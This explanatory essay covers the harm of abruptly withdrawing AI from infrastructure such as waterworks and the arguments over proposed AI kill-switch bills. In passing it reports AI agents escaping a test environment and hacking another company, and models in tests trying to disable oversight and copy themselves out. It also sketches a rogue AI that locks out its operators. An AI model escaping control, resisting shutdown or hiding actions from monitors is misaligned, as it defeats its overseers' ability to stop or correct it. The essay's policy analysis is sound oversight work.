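# Shutting down AI systems that run critical infrastructure: the harm of abrupt withdrawal and its use as an argument against oversight

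## How AI runs a plant, and what switching it off means

Critical infrastructure means systems, such as electricity, water, transport, hospitals and the food supply, whose failure would endanger public safety, the economy or essential services. The United States government divides it into sixteen sectors. Computers have controlled machinery in these sectors for decades, and some operators now also use artificial intelligence (AI). AI is software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and most recent systems do this using patterns learned from data. An AI system can recommend a chemical dose at a waterworks, or look for cracked tablets in a medicine factory and spoiled fruit on a conveyor.

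People who depend on such a plant may come to harm if its AI system stops without warning. An *abrupt withdrawal* is the loss of an AI system, whatever the cause, before its users have had time to replace it. A *staged withdrawal* removes the system in announced steps, with time to move to a substitute. Opponents of shutdown powers cite the harm from abrupt withdrawal in political arguments. A *shutdown power* is a government's legal authority to order that someone slow, suspend or stop an AI system. A *shutdown capability*, which the press calls a kill switch, is the technical means of stopping one, whoever uses it. A government can have the power even if nobody has built the capability. Both serve *oversight*, the ability of people in a company or government to check, correct or stop an AI system.

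The strength of the argument from harm depends a good deal on which jobs AI does in a plant and on what keeps running once it is switched off.

### From the sensor to the control room

Engineers call the computers, controllers and sensors that run physical equipment *operational technology*, to distinguish them from office information technology. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the parts in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). The basic unit is the control loop. At a water works, for example, a sensor measures the chlorine in the water leaving the plant. A controller compares the reading with a *set-point*, the target value, and computes a correction. An actuator, here a dosing pump, carries out the correction by changing the chlorine dose, and the sensor measures again. Loops like this repeat every few milliseconds to every few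 minutes for as long as the process runs.

The controller is often a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that stores and executes a fixed set of instructions. In the standard method, PID control, the correction is a weighted sum of the current gap between reading and set-point, the gap accumulated over time, and the speed at which the gap is changing. This requires neither machine learning nor a connection to the outside world. A plant that keeps such controllers therefore has a working layer of control beneath any AI it adds.

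Supervisory systems sit above the controllers. A refinery or treatment works on one site typically has a distributed control system. For pipelines, pumping stations and other equipment scattered over a region, operators use supervisory control and data acquisition, or SCADA. A figure in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023) puts the share of North American water utilities with SCADA at 93 per cent. The control centre polls its field sites at intervals, every five or sixty seconds in NIST's example, shows the values to the operators and sends down new set-points. Loops can be nested, so that a value from a supervisory loop becomes the set-point of a loop below it. Some field devices have enough programming to keep acting when the control centre sends nothing. Operators can also put a process into manual mode and run it entirely themselves.

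Dangerous processes have one more layer alongside the others, called a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and its only purpose is to trip the equipment and bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers traditionally kept it unconnected to the ordinary controls so that a fault there could not disable it, though some newer designs join the two. According to NIST, these systems are typically found in chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants, so a water works or bakery may not have one. Each system covers only events that its designers identified beforehand. It will trip if a tank exceeds its pressure limit, but it may not if a chemical dose is slightly wrong for this week's river water.

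### Four jobs for AI

Nine cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, mapped AI uses onto these layers in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They report that predictive models typically work in the layers from the sensors up to site-wide supervision, and large language models, the kind behind chatbots, in the business networks above. The effects of withdrawing an AI system depend less on its layer than on how its output connects to the equipment.

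An AI system that only advises has no such connection. It reads data from the supervisory system, detects early signs of a failing pump, and shows an alert or a recommended dose on a screen, where a person decides what to do. If it is withdrawn, the controllers, set-points and safety system keep working, but the operators lose the warnings. That can still hurt people, though more slowly. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skill of running equipment by hand and can overlook safety information that the AI has missed. A utility that dropped its manual inspections because the alerts were good is worse off after a withdrawal than before it bought the system.

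AI can do a larger job in the supervisory layer, where it chooses set-points such as the chlorine level or the dose of coagulant (which makes fine dirt clump and settle out). An ordinary controller then holds the plant to those set-points. If the AI stops, a sensibly built controller keeps the last set-point it received or returns to a preset default. The pumps keep running, and for a while nothing looks wrong. But the last set-point was chosen for the conditions at the time, and conditions change. After heavy rain, the river carries more mud and yesterday's dose no longer suits it. The danger grows until somebody enters a new set-point, at a rate that depends more on the weather and the water source than on the AI.

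Where AI drives equipment directly, it sends commands to the valve, pump or switch with no ordinary controller in between, so losing the AI breaks the control loop. The equipment then stays in its last position, moves to a preset failure position, or passes to a backup controller if the plant has one. Manual operation may not work, because some processes need a speed and regularity that, as NIST notes, people may be unable to supply reliably. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group of control-system suppliers convened by the International Society of Automation, rules out generative AI, the kind that composes text or other content, for autonomous control where a failure would have grave consequences. Generative AI can produce different outputs from the same input, so the group wants a person to make the final decision. The group is more accepting of other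 machine learning, whose behaviour engineers can largely verify.

The fourth job is in the software around the plant, which handles maintenance schedules, purchase orders, customer service and network intrusion detection. When this AI stops, the process is not affected that day, but delays build up. If nobody orders a chemical delivery, the plant has a dosing problem some weeks later, and the network is easier to attack while intrusion detection is off.

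Quality inspection, the main use of AI considered later for medicines and food, can fall under more than one of these jobs. A camera system gives advice if it marks a doubtful vial for a human inspector, but drives equipment if it operates the reject gate itself. Either way, once the AI is switched off, the factory must stop the line, check the goods another way or ship them unchecked.

### Where the model runs, and who can stop it

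An operator can run an AI model on a computer inside the plant or send data to a model that a provider hosts in a data centre. The on-site copy keeps working if the internet connection fails or the vendor goes out of business. The operator can still lose it when hardware breaks or a licence expires, and it becomes less accurate if nobody retrains it as the plant changes. The provider of a hosted model can switch it off, and one decision can affect every customer at the same time, as with the suspension of two models from the AI company Anthropic in June 2026.

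Many arrangements fall in between. CISA reports that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet to function. An operator can therefore come to depend on a remote service without deciding to. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, lists what a working AI system depends on, including model weights (the numbers that training produces), the services that run the model, hardware, cloud providers and update channels. Because separate organisations share these parts, one compromised part can expose all of those organisations at once. For example, two neighbouring water companies with different staff and pumps may use the same model.

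NIST estimates that operational technology often stays in place for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computing. Service support usually comes from one vendor, and few AI vendors have existed for that long. A plant that builds a hosted model into such long-lived equipment should expect to lose that model at least once before it replaces the equipment.

The causes of a withdrawal are various:

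- The operator may stop the AI because its output has become unreliable, usually at an hour of the operator's choosing.
- The vendor may retire the product, fail or change hands. Robert Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, asks in Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) what would happen to operations if an AI application disappeared overnight, and he names bankruptcy and acquisition as ways it could.
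- A government may order the vendor or the operator to stop. It need not be the government of the country where the plant stands, since a foreign vendor has to obey the law at home.
- An outage may take away the power, the network or the data centre.
- An attacker may disable the AI, or tamper with it so that the operators have to turn it off.

Losing the AI can have the same physical effect on the pumps and the people downstream whatever the cause, but the amount of notice varies. A power cut gives none. A government order can give months or none, depending on how officials write it, and so can a vendor's announcement. In an attack, the attacker may also have damaged the controllers beneath the AI, in which case the plant can't fall back on them.

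### What can stop, and for how long

Some processes have a *safe state*, a condition in which operators can leave them without causing harm. Operators can switch off a tablet press and leave the half-made batch where it is. A reactor full of hot chemicals is harder to stop safely, because closing the feed valves may not be enough and the cooling has to continue. In many other processes, a sudden halt itself causes harm. According to NIST, much industrial control is continuous, so operators must plan outages days or weeks ahead and can't fix a problem by restarting the computer, as an office would. Electricity grid operators have to match generation to demand from moment to moment, and a large mismatch can black out a region.

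A state that is safe for a plant's machinery may not be safe for the people who depend on the plant. The operators of a water treatment works, for example, can usually stop its pumps without damaging them, but the town still needs water to drink, fight fires and flush its drains. A safety system that shuts down the machinery protects the works but leaves the town with only the water already in the tanks. A *fallback*, which may be a simpler controller, an older model or people, must therefore keep producing clean water.

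Whether the fallback takes over soon enough depends on two lengths of time. *Buffer time* is how long a plant or supply chain can go without the lost function before people are harmed. *Takeover time* is how long the fallback takes to work properly after the AI system stops, including the time before anyone notices. For example, if a boiler fails in winter, the house may stay tolerably warm for six hours. If the family needs two hours to notice the cold, borrow electric heaters and set them up, they have four hours to spare. On a bitter night, the house may be too cold within ninety minutes, half an hour before the heaters are running.

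Notice changes the sum. If the boiler company warns the family a day ahead, they can fetch the heaters while the boiler still works. Write B for buffer time, T for takeover time and N for notice. People escape harm if

T ≤ B + N,

provided that the operators use the notice and the AI goes on working until the announced moment. An abrupt withdrawal is the case where N is zero, or too short to use. There are thus three ways of making a withdrawal less harmful: store more (tanks, stocks, spare capacity), practise the changeover, or announce the stop earlier. The inequality leaves out one thing, which is endurance. Borrowed heaters may overload the wiring by the second evening, and a crew that can run a plant by hand for one night may not manage it for a month. A fallback has to last until the AI returns or a permanent substitute replaces it.

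### How much AI controls today

How many people an abrupt withdrawal could harm depends on how many plants let AI set targets or move equipment. In October 2024, that number was unknown for water and energy. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, studied federal reports and research literature for a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They concluded that nobody knew how many of the thousands of organisations in finance, energy and water used AI, or for what. They found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology, and only limited use of older kinds of AI there. Their sources contained no current or near-term example of any AI in operational technology for water, but the federal documents on water were old and lacked detail.

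The most careful survey of water utilities, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, predates ChatGPT. It went to 366 of the 493 American systems that serve at least 100,000 people, and 49 gave valid answers. Twelve of the 49 had used some form of AI, but none had a fully integrated, continuing application. They were experimenting with predictions, running models by hand or connecting them to part of the system. Four had applied AI to treatment, which uses chemicals, and most of the rest to the distribution network. The sampling error is about 13 percentage points either way. That margin doesn't account for bias from the 13 per cent response rate, since utilities with no interest in AI may have ignored the email. Some respondents may also have had AI inside bought-in equipment without knowing it. Of the 37 utilities that had not used AI or were unsure, 25 said they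 planned to use it, or might, within five years.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin. *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), from the trade magazine WaterWorld, presents a survey of 100 water professionals and calls AI adoption "almost nonexistent", but it covers the upkeep of pipes and equipment, not chemical dosing. Xylem (2026), which sells water technology, cites a more hopeful figure from the market-research firm Bluefield Research, which documented 107 utility-led AI initiatives in 2025 across North America, Europe, Latin America, the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. That figure counts projects, which may include chatbots for billing questions. It does not show what share of plants use AI, or whether the AI advises operators or controls the plant.

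On this evidence, AI in waterworks mostly advises, where it is used at all, and a plant that could not dose its chemicals without AI would be unusual. The samples are small and partly dated, so a new survey could overturn this judgement. A questionnaire to management would also miss the "shadow AI" that Thapa and colleagues describe, which staff use for troubleshooting or writing code without approval or any record.

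Other industries seem to have gone further. In early 2026 Lee wrote that some early adopters were putting AI controllers directly into operations, and he reported serious discussion and a few deployments of AI that makes decisions in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Dragos, which sells security for such plants, gives no numbers, so his account suggests a trend but doesn't show its scale. The suppliers' briefing *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* also says that most makers of industrial control systems already offer AI in their products, but this doesn't show that plants have installed it or let it control equipment.

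None of these works gives a figure for medicines or food. The surveys cover water, and Crichton and colleagues looked for examples only in finance, energy and water. They mention a US Department of Homeland Security list that sorts more than 150 uses of AI, across all sixteen sectors, into ten categories. The department did not specify the individual uses, so the list cannot show how many drug or food factories use AI on the production line, or whether a person still decides to reject a batch.

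## The case that harm from withdrawal counts against shutdown powers

Few plants may depend on AI today, but a law that Congress passes now would still apply when many more do. Opponents of shutdown powers argue mainly about that future, and most are responding to two American bills. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Days later two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to keep a shutdown capability and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require the capability, but Kennedy said that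 companies, not the government, would decide when to use it, as Anews reported.

Critics of these bills often treat four arguments as one. They say that stopping a widely used system would itself do great damage, that attackers could take over the shutdown switch, that governments would abuse it, and that a broad mandate would cover harmless software. One can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

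### Damage from the stop itself

In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet, a technology chief at the security company Illumio, says business workflows "could be disrupted overnight" if a model suddenly becomes unavailable. He thinks a kill switch could cause economic harm if someone uses it too readily or without clear standards. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are likely to depend on the same few models, while a large company can pay for a range of them. The Indian Express (2026) raises the same concern about power grids and financial systems, which are so interconnected that a sudden loss of AI could disrupt daily life.

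Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen go further in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They imagine a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control, is attacking the electricity grid and has changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. In their view, a kill switch would not solve this problem and would bring new dangers to the infrastructure on which the economy depends. This is the hardest version of the damage argument to answer, because a switch could shut down the obedient systems that water companies and hospitals use and still miss the rogue one. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point gave ITPro a reason to expect this when she said that AI runs on phones, laptops, networks and data centres, and "you'd have to find all of it".

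The argument comes down to a comparison of two costs. Let p be the chance that a suspect AI system does serious harm if the operator leaves it on, and L the size of that harm in money. Let T be the takeover time and B the buffer time, as before, and let c be the harm per hour once the buffer has run out. The expected costs are

leaving the system on: p × L

withdrawing it without notice: c × max(0, T − B).

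The "max" means that withdrawal costs nothing if the fallback is working before the buffer runs out.

Suppose a water company learns of a fault in the AI that sets its chemical doses. Its engineers estimate a 1 per cent chance that the fault will cause $50 million of harm, so the expected harm of leaving the AI on is $500,000. If the company switches the AI off, the crew needs 20 hours to get the plant running properly by hand, but the tanks hold only 12 hours of water. Each of the 8 hours without clean water does $100,000 of harm, for a total of $800,000, so the company should leave the faulty AI on. If the crew had practised and needed only 10 hours, withdrawal would do no harm and the company should switch the AI off.

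With the other original figures unchanged, the two costs are equal if the chance of harm is 1.6 per cent or if the takeover takes 17 hours. The same fault in the same AI can therefore justify shutting it down at one plant and leaving it running at another.

The main reply to the damage argument is that the harm from withdrawal depends heavily on how well the plant has prepared, which the owner can change. Guccione himself tells companies to treat continuity planning as an operational imperative. This preparation would be worth having even without a shutdown law, since a vendor's bankruptcy or a data centre failure could also leave the crew to run the plant without the AI. A shutdown law does add another cause of withdrawal, one that could affect every customer at once. That is a reason to worry about how officials use the power while plants are unprepared, but a weaker reason to deny them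 the power permanently.

The formula leaves out several things, some of which favour shutdown and others waiting. It treats every loss as money that somebody can repay. If officials leave a suspect system on for another day to learn more, they can usually still switch it off tomorrow, which favours waiting. But they can't if the system has copied itself out of reach by then. Kennedy raised a similar concern when he warned the Senate that a model able to improve itself might escape human control. A shutdown can also do lasting harm, because switching the AI back on after a false alarm doesn't help people who have already fallen ill from the untreated water.

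The formula also covers only one plant. If two plants lose the same AI and share the only crew that can run them by hand, the second must wait until the crew finishes at the first. Its takeover time rises to 40 hours, and its loss rises from $800,000 to $2.8 million. With a hundred plants, the delays could be far worse, and no neighbouring works could send water. But all hundred plants would also share any fault in the model, so the harm from leaving it on rises too.

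The probability p is also hard to estimate. An engineer can estimate how long a tank will last, but nobody has comparable data on how often an advanced AI system will get out of control, and the result can depend on the guess. If the feared loss is $50 billion, a chance of one in ten thousand makes the expected loss $5 million, and the water company should switch off its AI even with the slow crew. Bambauer and Nguyen regard such scenarios as science fiction and want regulation to address problems that automated systems have long had. Supporters of the bills reply that the Hugging Face attack has already happened. Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give a small, unmeasured probability against a nearly certain disruption.

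### A switch that attackers could use

Unlike the damage argument, which concerns shutdowns that somebody orders, the security argument would apply even if no official ever ordered one, because it holds that having a switch at all is dangerous. Its fullest statement is CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, a commentary that Luke O'Grady probably wrote. Its author mentions having criticised the Chip Security Act, a bill about tracking advanced computer chips, and O'Grady signed a critique of that bill for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law that has a nearly identical passage about the Clipper Chip.

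The commentary classes the kill switch as a backdoor, a weakness that engineers put into a product on purpose, and argues, "You don't secure a system by building a way to break into it." Attackers will look for the switch and defenders will have to guard it, and the commentary predicts that the defenders will lose more often than not. As AI agents spread through banks, power grids and water systems, this point of failure would spread with them.

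The National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip in 1993 to encrypt voice and data while guaranteeing the government a way to read them. Each message carried a block of data, called the Law Enforcement Access Field, that allowed this access. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T revealed a serious flaw in the field. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, only one commercial phone ever included the chip, and support in Congress and the Clinton administration disappeared.

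The commentary concedes that the analogy has limits. Clipper put the secrecy of messages at risk, while a kill switch puts the availability of a service at risk. A spy can read messages for years without anyone noticing, but customers notice at once when a service stops, and the provider can start restoring it. This helps somewhat if a plant has a day's water in its tanks, but very little if it has only a ten-minute buffer.

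The history also supports the argument less well than the commentary suggests. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could forge the access field so that the government could not read their messages. The commentary instead describes the flaw as one that let unauthorised parties exploit the backdoor. The mandatory mechanism failed because users could evade it, which is closer to the fear that a rogue AI will evade its kill switch than to the fear that a hacker will trigger it.

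The most direct reply is that hosted models already have a shutdown switch, and an attacker who captured the provider's internal controls could use it today. DW explains that under the House bill, the company would disable or throttle a number of technical processes rather than flip a physical switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes without waiting for a law. Some customers now ask for similar controls in their contracts, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

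The case therefore depends on how much risk a mandate adds to the existing risk. A mandate could add some because a company that must be able to stop everything within minutes may require fewer people to approve a stop, and because an attacker could forge an official order. To continue the invented example, suppose the mandate adds a 2 per cent chance each year of a malicious shutdown, a figure nobody has measured. For the water company with the slow crew, that is 2 per cent of $800,000, or $16,000 a year, which is small for one plant but would add up to a large sum across a country.

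The reply is much weaker when the model runs on a computer inside the plant. The operator can switch that computer off, but the developer may have no connection to it. A law requiring the developer to stop the model remotely would force the plant to open an outside connection to the network that runs its pumps, so the commentary's objection seems right here. Congress could avoid the problem by limiting the duty to models that developers host themselves, but that would leave no remote switch for copies held by others, which are the ones Wilson says somebody would have to find.

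Kill switches inside computer chips raise the same difficulty. O'Grady's signed critique warns that they could put lives at risk in health care or critical infrastructure if the systems around the chips have no proper shutdown or failover (automatic switching to a backup), so the risk again depends on preparation. Sources disagree about whether the Chip Security Act requires such switches. CyberScoop's commentary claims that it does. O'Grady's critique says the Senate version would require two departments to examine the feasibility of modifying how illicitly acquired chips work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches.

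### Misuse by governments

A government that can switch off an AI system to protect the public can also switch it off to punish a company or pressure another country. The more people depend on the system, the greater the threat, so a minister gains more leverage from being able to stop the software that runs a city's water supply than from being able to stop a chatbot.

Opponents of shutdown powers can cite government internet shutdowns as a precedent. *Not Like an Egyptian* (2015) recounts how the Egyptian government shut off internet access across the country on 28 January 2011, during mass demonstrations against President Hosni Mubarak. When the US Congress considered an "internet kill switch" bill, Berin Szoka of the think tank TechFreedom objected that even a tight definition of critical infrastructure would not prevent abuse unless courts could review the decision.

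In 2026 the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law that officials had historically kept for foreign adversaries such as Huawei, and a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. In June of that year the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company could not check its users' nationality at that scale, so everyone lost access. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, in which he concludes that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

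CyberScoop's commentary adds the commercial concern that foreign governments may refuse to run American agents if they know the developer must be able to shut them down remotely. Some Europeans already fear that Washington could turn off American technology at will, and Europe is developing alternatives. The commentary also objects that the House bill would give CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, too much discretion over what counts as a frontier AI risk.

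Supporters of the bill draw the opposite lesson from the June order. Lieu writes that Washington had to improvise with a trade instrument not designed for AI emergencies. It had no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected customers around the world. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. Officials took both of the 2026 actions without any shutdown statute, which supports his point. Blocking the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the export and procurement laws in place.

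But passing the bill would also leave the older powers in place. Unless a new statute restricted them too, a future administration could use whichever power had the fewest conditions. Lieu's reply is therefore a good argument only for a law that makes the new procedure the sole lawful route to a shutdown and lets a court review the order. Kennedy's bill avoids this problem by leaving the decision to the companies, but a company asked to stop its best-selling model would lose revenue by agreeing.

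### A mandate that reaches harmless uses

On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. He argued that AI would soon be in every part of the economy, including search engines and medicine, and asked, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" The next day, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), he told reporters that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor. He wanted Congress to hear first from people who work in that industry.

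Paul's objection, as these outlets report it, is about breadth and haste. His example could also suggest that a shutdown would hurt patients, but he did not claim this, and that argument needs a different answer.

Kennedy describes the bill as covering anyone who sells "an advanced AI model" in the United States. A doctor who buys a prescription checker doesn't sell a model, and neither does a small firm that builds the checker on someone else's model, so neither would seem to have to install a kill switch. A vague definition of "advanced" could still catch simple software, but lawmakers can fix the definition. Kennedy himself called the bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

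The effect on the patient is harder to prevent by law. If the checker runs on a hosted model and the developer stops that model, the checker stops too, even if it was harmless. A general-purpose model may be looking for dangerous drug combinations for one customer while it helps another break into a network, and no definition of an advanced model will separate the two uses. This is the damage argument again, and the same comparison of harms applies. A pharmacy loses little if its staff can check prescriptions by hand within the hour, but it could lose a great deal if it has cut its staff because the software was so good.

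The House bill would let the department order a shutdown only after an incident such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). This would keep officials from shutting down a model over a trivial fault, but every developer within the bill's scope would still have to maintain the ability to shut its models down. CyberScoop's commentary criticizes that scope because the bill measures risk by company revenue and computing power, and neither shows how dangerous a rogue agent is. The draft also exempts incidents during structured tests, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so the exemption might cover the event that prompted the bill. These are good criticisms of the draft,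 but they would lose their force if Congress changed it.

California had a similar dispute over SB 1047, a state bill that would have mandated a kill switch. The trade group NetChoice opposed the bill in *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership*, arguing that it imposed strict requirements on an infant technology because of hypothetical risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Nearly two years later, on 18 September 2026, he set up a panel of experts and told it to consider a kill switch, The Indian Express reports.

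### Opposing a bill and opposing oversight

None of the main critics argues that AI should go unchecked. CyberScoop's commentary urges Congress to reject the AI Kill Switch Act but supports mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear rules on who pays for harm, once the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation finishes its security standards for agents. Bambauer and Nguyen want rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards.

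The executives in ITPro's article warn about disruption, but they are hardly opponents of shutdown powers, and quoting only their warnings misrepresents their position. Guccione thinks a kill switch would set an emergency baseline for developers and give customers controls they could verify instead of taking a vendor's word. Barlet expects clear requirements to make organisations more willing to invest in AI. Their warnings are mostly advice to customers to list the AI models they depend on, arrange a fallback for the important ones, and avoid relying on a single provider.

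The alternatives that critics propose would not stop an agent that is already misbehaving. Testing and security standards mainly reduce risk before an agent goes into service. The threat of liability may make a developer more careful, but the developer pays only after the harm. Resilience keeps services such as water running while something goes wrong elsewhere. A critic who offers these measures in place of a shutdown power is relying on the developer to stop its own model quickly and at its own expense. That may be reasonable for some developers, but critics need to justify it.

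A critic who objects to vague triggers or the lack of court review could support an amended bill. The view that harm from withdrawal is decisive, whatever the terms, is harder to maintain, because patients and water customers lose the same service when a company shuts the system down. Anyone who holds that view would have to oppose Kennedy's bill as well as Lieu's, along with the voluntary shutdown controls that developers are already building.

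In Congress the distinction has made little difference so far. Kennedy turned down Paul's committee because he thought another study would only cause delay, and he told Fox News that his party did not want to do anything about AI. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called the episode the latest of several failed attempts to advance AI legislation.

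## The case for shutdown powers that allow for the harm

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act agree with its critics that AI is moving into services people cannot do without, but they think an off switch is most needed there. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who introduced the bill with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, argues in a statement from his office that AI is shifting from answering questions to taking actions, such as controlling transport systems. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an AI system that goes wrong while controlling a chlorine pump changes the town's water even if nobody is watching.

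On this view, the harm from abrupt withdrawal is a reason to prepare for shutdowns while keeping the power to order them. A train's emergency brake can throw standing passengers to the floor, but railways keep the brake and fit handrails to reduce the risk.

### Why dependence does not favour leaving the system on

The earlier comparison of costs supports this position. The invented waterworks risked $50 million by leaving a faulty AI on and $800,000 by switching it off, so the break-even chance of the larger loss was 1.6 per cent. If the works served ten times as many people, eight hours without clean water and a wrong dose would each do ten times the harm, and the break-even chance would still be 1.6 per cent. Greater dependence therefore increases both losses without changing the balance between them. A poor fallback does shift the balance towards leaving a suspect system on, but the owner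 can improve the fallback in advance.

The example also concerned a fault that engineers only suspected. If the AI has already ignored an instruction and begun to raise the dose, engineers might put the chance of the loss at 50 per cent. The expected harm of leaving it on is then $25 million, about thirty times the cost of withdrawing it.

The argument is weaker when many plants share a model. If the AI misbehaves at one plant and the government stops it at a hundred, the other ninety-nine are harmed by the withdrawal even though they may never have had the fault. Supporters therefore need a power that lets the government stop part of a service as well as all of it.

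Several of the bill's backers worry more that a shutdown might not work. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees the largest developers can shut down their own systems. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. If he is right, developers need to build and test the switch before an emergency. MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal".

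Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network adds that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets, though he offers no figures to support this prediction. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is weak evidence of how voters would feel if a government order cut off their own water or hospital care.

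### An off switch in the market

The idea of a legal off switch is older than these bills. In *Building an Off Switch for AI*, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2023) argued against the view that competition between companies and countries had made dangerous AI unstoppable. Private companies build the most advanced models because they expect to sell them, she reasoned, so a law that closes the market to a model also removes the reason to invest in it. Advanced economies already control who may take part in their markets. Companies must register, employers must check that workers have permission to work, and banks must check who their customers are. Hadfield notes that frontier models need no registration, although even hot-dog carts do.

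With Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, she proposes a national registry for models at roughly the level of GPT-4 or above. At first, developers would only have to disclose, in confidence, details such as a model's training data, size, known capabilities and safety test results. It would be illegal to sell, buy or give away an unregistered model. The government could then ban a model's sale or distribution by cancelling its registration.

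Buyers would do most of the enforcement, as a bank's lawyers do when they refuse a suspicious account, so the government would not need a large police force for AI. Hadfield accepts that some people would cheat, but she wants prosecutors to be able to charge them.

For a water company, deregistration has an advantage over a remote switch because nothing needs to happen to the software at the moment the registration ends. Officials could set a date some months ahead and give plants time to change over. The rule would also cover copies of a model that run inside a plant, without forcing the plant to open a connection to the developer.

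Hadfield's switch works only on people who obey the law. A law-abiding water utility would stop using the model on the required date, but an agent that had escaped onto stolen computers would keep running. The switch is therefore better suited to withdrawing a product with a newly discovered weakness than to stopping an attack in progress.

### Who and what the House bill covers

The AI Kill Switch Act is meant for emergencies. The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. The details below come from a draft dated ten days earlier, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the same thresholds, reporting deadline and penalties for the introduced bill, but it doesn't describe the clauses on backups or proportionality, so the sponsors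 could have changed those before introducing the bill.

The draft covers AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that offers such a system to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company need not have developed the model and may instead run a product that contains one. Operators that use the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes are exempt.

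The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter. For each update, the Secretary would have to consider what the systems can do and how developers release the model weights. This partly answers the complaint that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger, but it also means officials could change the scope every year.

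A waterworks that buys AI would not be a covered company. The duties fall on its supplier, or on its supplier's supplier.

The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
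- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Press summaries tend to stress deaths and dollar losses, but the draft sets a minimum level of harm only for the second kind of incident. Its examples of lost control include a system that disobeys instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure. A water dosing system that once kept to its own target despite an operator's command could qualify even if nobody drank unsafe water. The draft thus makes an order easiest to trigger where a shutdown could do the most harm. This follows from supporters' view of where the danger lies,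 but it makes protecting dependent services more important.

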